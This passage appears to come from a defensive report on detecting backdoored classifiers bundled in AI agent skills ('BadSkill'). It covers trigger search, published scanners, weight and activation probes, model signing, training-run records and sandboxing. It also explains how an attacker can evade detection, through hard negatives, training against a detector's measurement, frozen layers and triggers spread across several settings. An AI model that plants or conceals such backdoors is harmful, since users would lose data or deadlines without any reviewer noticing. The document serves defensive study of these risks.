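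A reviewer can partly solve the problem of number fields by sending structured invocations to the bundled classifier without running the rest of the skill. With 20 source units, 20 destination units and whole numbers up to 10,000, the unit converter has 4 million combinations. By a rough calculation, one data-center graphics processor could run them all through BadSkill's smallest classifier in about an hour. The reviewer would then look for the few inputs with high scores. Trying every value wouldn't work for text fields, which have far too many.

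When testing the whole skill, the tester again has to record side effects as well as answers. One run per combination may miss the trigger. In BadSkill's main test, which added no typos, the two classifiers that did worst on note cleanup missed 4.8% of triggered requests. At that rate, testing each combination with two different sets of notes would cut the chance of missing the trigger to about 0.2%, if the misses are independent.

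### Reconstructing the trigger

A reviewer who has the model's weights can search for the trigger instead of waiting for a test to hit it. This is called trigger reconstruction or trigger inversion. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that older methods of this kind may work on classifiers with a few output categories but struggle with language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. BadSkill's classifiers have only two categories, so their triggers look easier to reconstruct.

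The two-input classifier from the section on triggers shows how a tester could search for a trigger. With the weights 4, 4 and −6, an ordinary request has a logit of −6. Changing the preset to "compact-v3" raises it to −2, and then changing the heading mode to "keep-short" raises it to 2. A tester could try the five presets, keep the one with the highest logit, and then try the four heading modes. This takes at most nine tests, while trying every pair takes 20.

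A larger network can give near-misses the same low score as any other request, so a search would have no rising scores to follow toward the trigger. Training on hard negatives teaches the network to do roughly this. Nobody has published a test of whether the scores from BadSkill's classifiers could guide such a search.

The reviewer also has to know what a high score should mean. In BadSkill, the classifier has no legitimate purpose, so any request with a high score is suspicious. But the page-sorting classifier is supposed to give high scores to scanned pages. A backdoor in it would show up as a small group of pages with wrong scores, and the reviewer would need correct labels to recognize them.

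Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for backdoored language models that generate text. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collect 510 outputs using different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger.
2. Find strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
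3. Score each string as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from usual. It also leaves a pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token influences the others.
4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and check whether any of them sharply changes the answers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a hostile sentence after a trigger, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. At that rate, a marketplace that scanned 1,000 clean models would have to investigate about 200 false alarms.

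The search is easier because many backdoors also respond to parts of their trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. BadSkill uses hard negatives for this purpose.

This scanner can't run on an unmodified BadSkill classifier, which outputs two logits rather than text and so can't write out its training examples. A reviewer could replace the classifier's output layer with the original one from the public language model, but this would probably reveal little because its training as a classifier didn't teach it to reproduce text. The scanner also looks for a single string, while BadSkill's triggers are spread over several settings.

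Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the company's scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response and needs the model's files. A reviewer has those files when a skill includes its model, but not when the skill calls a model over the network.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a newer method that examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. It compares the model's early layers with those of the public model it came from and measures how strongly the changes in the weights act on each token in the vocabulary. It then ranks the tokens by comparing these measurements with those from a few clean models. The highest-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small language models.

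Khilar then attacked the method by adding its measurement to the training loss as a penalty. This hid the trigger from the method completely, and the backdoor still worked every time. BadSkill's attacker chooses the training loss, so they could do the same. BadSkill's smallest classifier also kept 18 of its 24 layers unchanged from the public model, so its early layers contain no trace of the trigger. The method still worked on 12 of 14 models whose early layers the attacker had frozen, but those models were text generators with trigger phrases, not classifiers.

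Other researchers have tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known backdoor action and searched for the circumstances that would cause it. A skill reviewer faces a similar problem after finding a suspicious branch in the code without knowing what activates it. The researchers' methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes training that enables a poisoned language model to output its own trigger, but this can't be applied to a classifier that outputs only two numbers.

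### Reading a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to recognize a pattern in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a backdoored language model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Some of the probes worked even though their training examples did not contain the trigger.

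A probe can only react to a request that the model is processing, so it won't detect the trigger during vetting unless a test request contains the trigger. A probe could be more useful as a monitor while people use the skill. But it would add very little to a BadSkill classifier, because the classifier's output layer computes its two logits directly from 896 activations and so is already a kind of probe for the trigger.

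Detecting a trigger inside a model also doesn't show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features reliably responded to the trigger, but turning them off rarely stopped the change of language.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to detect backdoors by comparing a suspect model with a trusted public one. The researchers trained the trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts didn't include the trigger, so the trusted model didn't learn the hidden behavior. Prompts on which the two models then disagreed were likely to be related to the backdoor.

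All eight backdoored models in the study showed a clear signal when they received their triggers. One trigger was compositional, producing a political slant only when a prompt both claimed a connection to the federal government and asked for a policy position. Triggered prompts scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near-misses scored 3.7. This gap was the smallest of the eight, but one compositional trigger is too few to tell whether combining conditions caused it.

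High scores for near-misses can help a reviewer find the trigger, but this depends on the near-miss and the trigger being related in meaning. Prompts about Harry Potter are related to a trigger about Harry Potter, but it is far less clear that "compact-v2" is related to "compact-v3" in the same way. The researchers don't expect the method to find arbitrary, memorized triggers using ordinary prompts alone, and they caution that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no backdoor.

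None of these published tests used a small classifier with a trigger spread over several structured settings. The table lists the main obstacle to using each method on such a classifier.

| Method | What the researchers tested | Obstacle for a BadSkill classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Text generators with 270 million to 14 billion parameters | The classifier writes no text |
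| Weight comparison by Khilar | Text generators with up to about 500 million parameters | The early layers may be unchanged, and the attacker can train against the method |
| Activation probes | Backdoored text generators | A triggered request has to arrive first |
| Activation matching | Text generators with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Arbitrary preset names have few related prompts |

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain two-layer networks so that no efficient test can find it, even with the full weights. The proof assumes that two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, are hard to solve.

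Khilar points out that such proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. BadSkill's attacker instead trains them on poisoned data. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that if ordinary training can install a backdoor, someone with the weights can in principle reconstruct it. If so, BadSkill's triggers are detectable in principle, but the argument doesn't provide a practical way to find them. An attacker who publishes a model can also construct its weights without ordinary training.

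### What a signature proves

Signing a model lets reviewers check where it came from, even if they can't tell what it has learned. The publisher's software hashes each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the files have not changed.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification for signing models this way. It works with Sigstore, a service that can link a signature to an online account and record it in a public log, so publishers don't have to protect a permanent key.

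A valid signature proves that whoever controls the key or account signed these exact files, but not that the model behaves well. An attacker can validly sign a backdoored classifier, and so can an honest author who unknowingly started from a poisoned model. For this reason, Tie and colleagues call integrity checks useful but incomplete.

Signatures do stop someone from replacing an approved model with another. If a skill downloads its weights after installation, the package can list the expected hash and reject any other file. Test results apply only to the exact weights the reviewer tested, so a marketplace needs the hash to know whether the results are still valid. If one skill is found to have a backdoored model, the marketplace can also use the hash to find every other skill with the same file.

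A fuller record would include how the publisher made the model. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for such records in ordinary software. Its first build level requires a record of how the software was built. The second requires a hosted build platform to create and sign the record, and the third also requires the platform to prevent the software's author from forging it.

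For a model, the build would be the training run. If a trusted platform trained the classifier and recorded a hash of its dataset, a reviewer could confirm that the author had submitted the real training data and not a copy without the triggered examples. The real data could expose the trigger quickly. For note cleanup, all 26 triggered training examples are labeled 1 and are supposed to combine "compact-v3" with "keep-short", so anyone who sorted the data by label would probably notice the pattern, even with a few typos.

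This would require skill authors to train their models on an approved platform and show reviewers their data, which may be private. SLSA requires only a best-effort list of inputs, even at its third level, so a marketplace would have to set a stricter rule for datasets. The starting model would need a trustworthy record too.

### Limiting access and reviewing models separately

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses a process can use. Under the principle of least privilege, each process gets only the access its task needs. The note-cleanup script only needs to read the notes and return a new version, so it gets no access to the network, the user's passwords or the rest of the disk.

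Many agents give skills much more access. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill ran real ransomware. After the user approved the skill once, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. They also cite a campaign of malicious skills that reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026 and stole login keys and cloud credentials from developers' computers. Blocking the scripts' access to those keys and credentials would have prevented the theft.

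Tight limits on network and credential access would probably not affect most skills. Pandey and colleagues found signs of network access in 31% of the 6,309 listings they examined and of credential access in 13%. An agent could therefore block both by default and make exceptions for the skills that need them. The figures come from reading the files, so they may miss some skills or count access that a skill never uses.

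Exceptions would work better if the agent enforced what each author declares. In older systems with enforced permissions, such as Android, an app couldn't use access it hadn't requested, so developers usually asked for more than they needed. Pandey and colleagues found that skill authors, by contrast, more often understate what their files can do. If the sandbox blocked everything a skill didn't declare, an incomplete declaration would break the skill, and its author would have to correct the declaration. ChatGPT already limited plugins in this way, allowing only the operations listed in their manifests.

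A sandbox can also help detect a backdoor. If BadSkill's note-cleanup payload tried to write its marker file, the sandbox would block the attempt and could log it along with the settings that triggered it. The agent could then send that log to the marketplace, so one triggered request could protect every other user of the skill.

A sandbox, like other limits on actions, can't stop a payload that stays within the skill's permissions, such as one that removes a deadline from the notes. It may also have flaws that let a program escape.

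Marketplaces could apply stricter limits and checks to skills that include or download a model. Tie and colleagues recommend different trust and review policies for these skills. In a separate review, marketplaces could ask the skill's author what the model decides, why the skill needs it and how its output affects the code. The note-cleanup skill's author would have trouble explaining why it needs its classifier, which contributes nothing to the notes. This review would take longer than an ordinary one, but only skills that include or download a model would need it.

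Sometimes the simplest remedy is to remove the model. If a classifier's decision depends only on which of five presets and four heading modes are selected, a reviewer can run it once on each of the 20 combinations and replace it with an easy-to-read table of its outputs. In the note-cleanup skill, 19 rows would contain a 0, and the row for "compact-v3" and "keep-short" would contain a 1, revealing the trigger.

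A table can replace a skill's bundled model only when the decision depends on a short list of settings. Nobody can write a complete table for recognizing complaints in customer messages, for example. A skill that recognizes complaints could use the agent's main model instead, at a higher cost per message.

### The remedies applied to note cleanup

The costs in this table are rough estimates, since nobody has tested these remedies on a BadSkill package.

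| Remedy | Effect on the note-cleanup backdoor | Cost | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing every pair of settings | Very likely finds the trigger if the tester has every preset and heading mode | Minutes to hours for each skill | A trigger that depends on the notes' text |
| Inspecting the model | Might find the trigger | Expert time and a graphics processor for each model | A model trained to resist inspection |
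| Checking a signature | Shows who signed the classifier and whether it has changed | Seconds for each installation | A backdoored model signed by its author |
| Recording the training run | Probably exposes the trigger in the labeled data | High for authors and platforms | A poisoned starting model |
| Sandboxing | Blocks the marker file and records the attempt | Substantial to build, then small for each skill | Harmful changes to the notes |
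| Replacing the model with rules | Removes the classifier and exposes the trigger | An hour or so of a developer's time | Nothing from the model, but the task may need one |

A sandbox is the best first step for an agent's developers, because it protects users from many payloads even if nobody finds the trigger. It also works against ordinary malware, which is far more common in the skills researchers have examined. A marketplace could then ask authors to replace unnecessary models with rules, and could test the models that remain. Model inspection is the least ready of these methods for routine use on classifiers.

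Even together, these measures could miss some backdoors. Suppose the bundled model does help rewrite the notes but drops a deadline whenever they mention a certain customer. Testing could miss the trigger because the tester has no complete list of customers. The author's signature would still be valid, and the sandbox would allow the skill to return the edited notes. A user who depends on the deadlines could have the agent's main model compare the original notes with the edited ones. This would use extra tokens for every request, but it could catch the missing deadline without anyone knowing the trigger.
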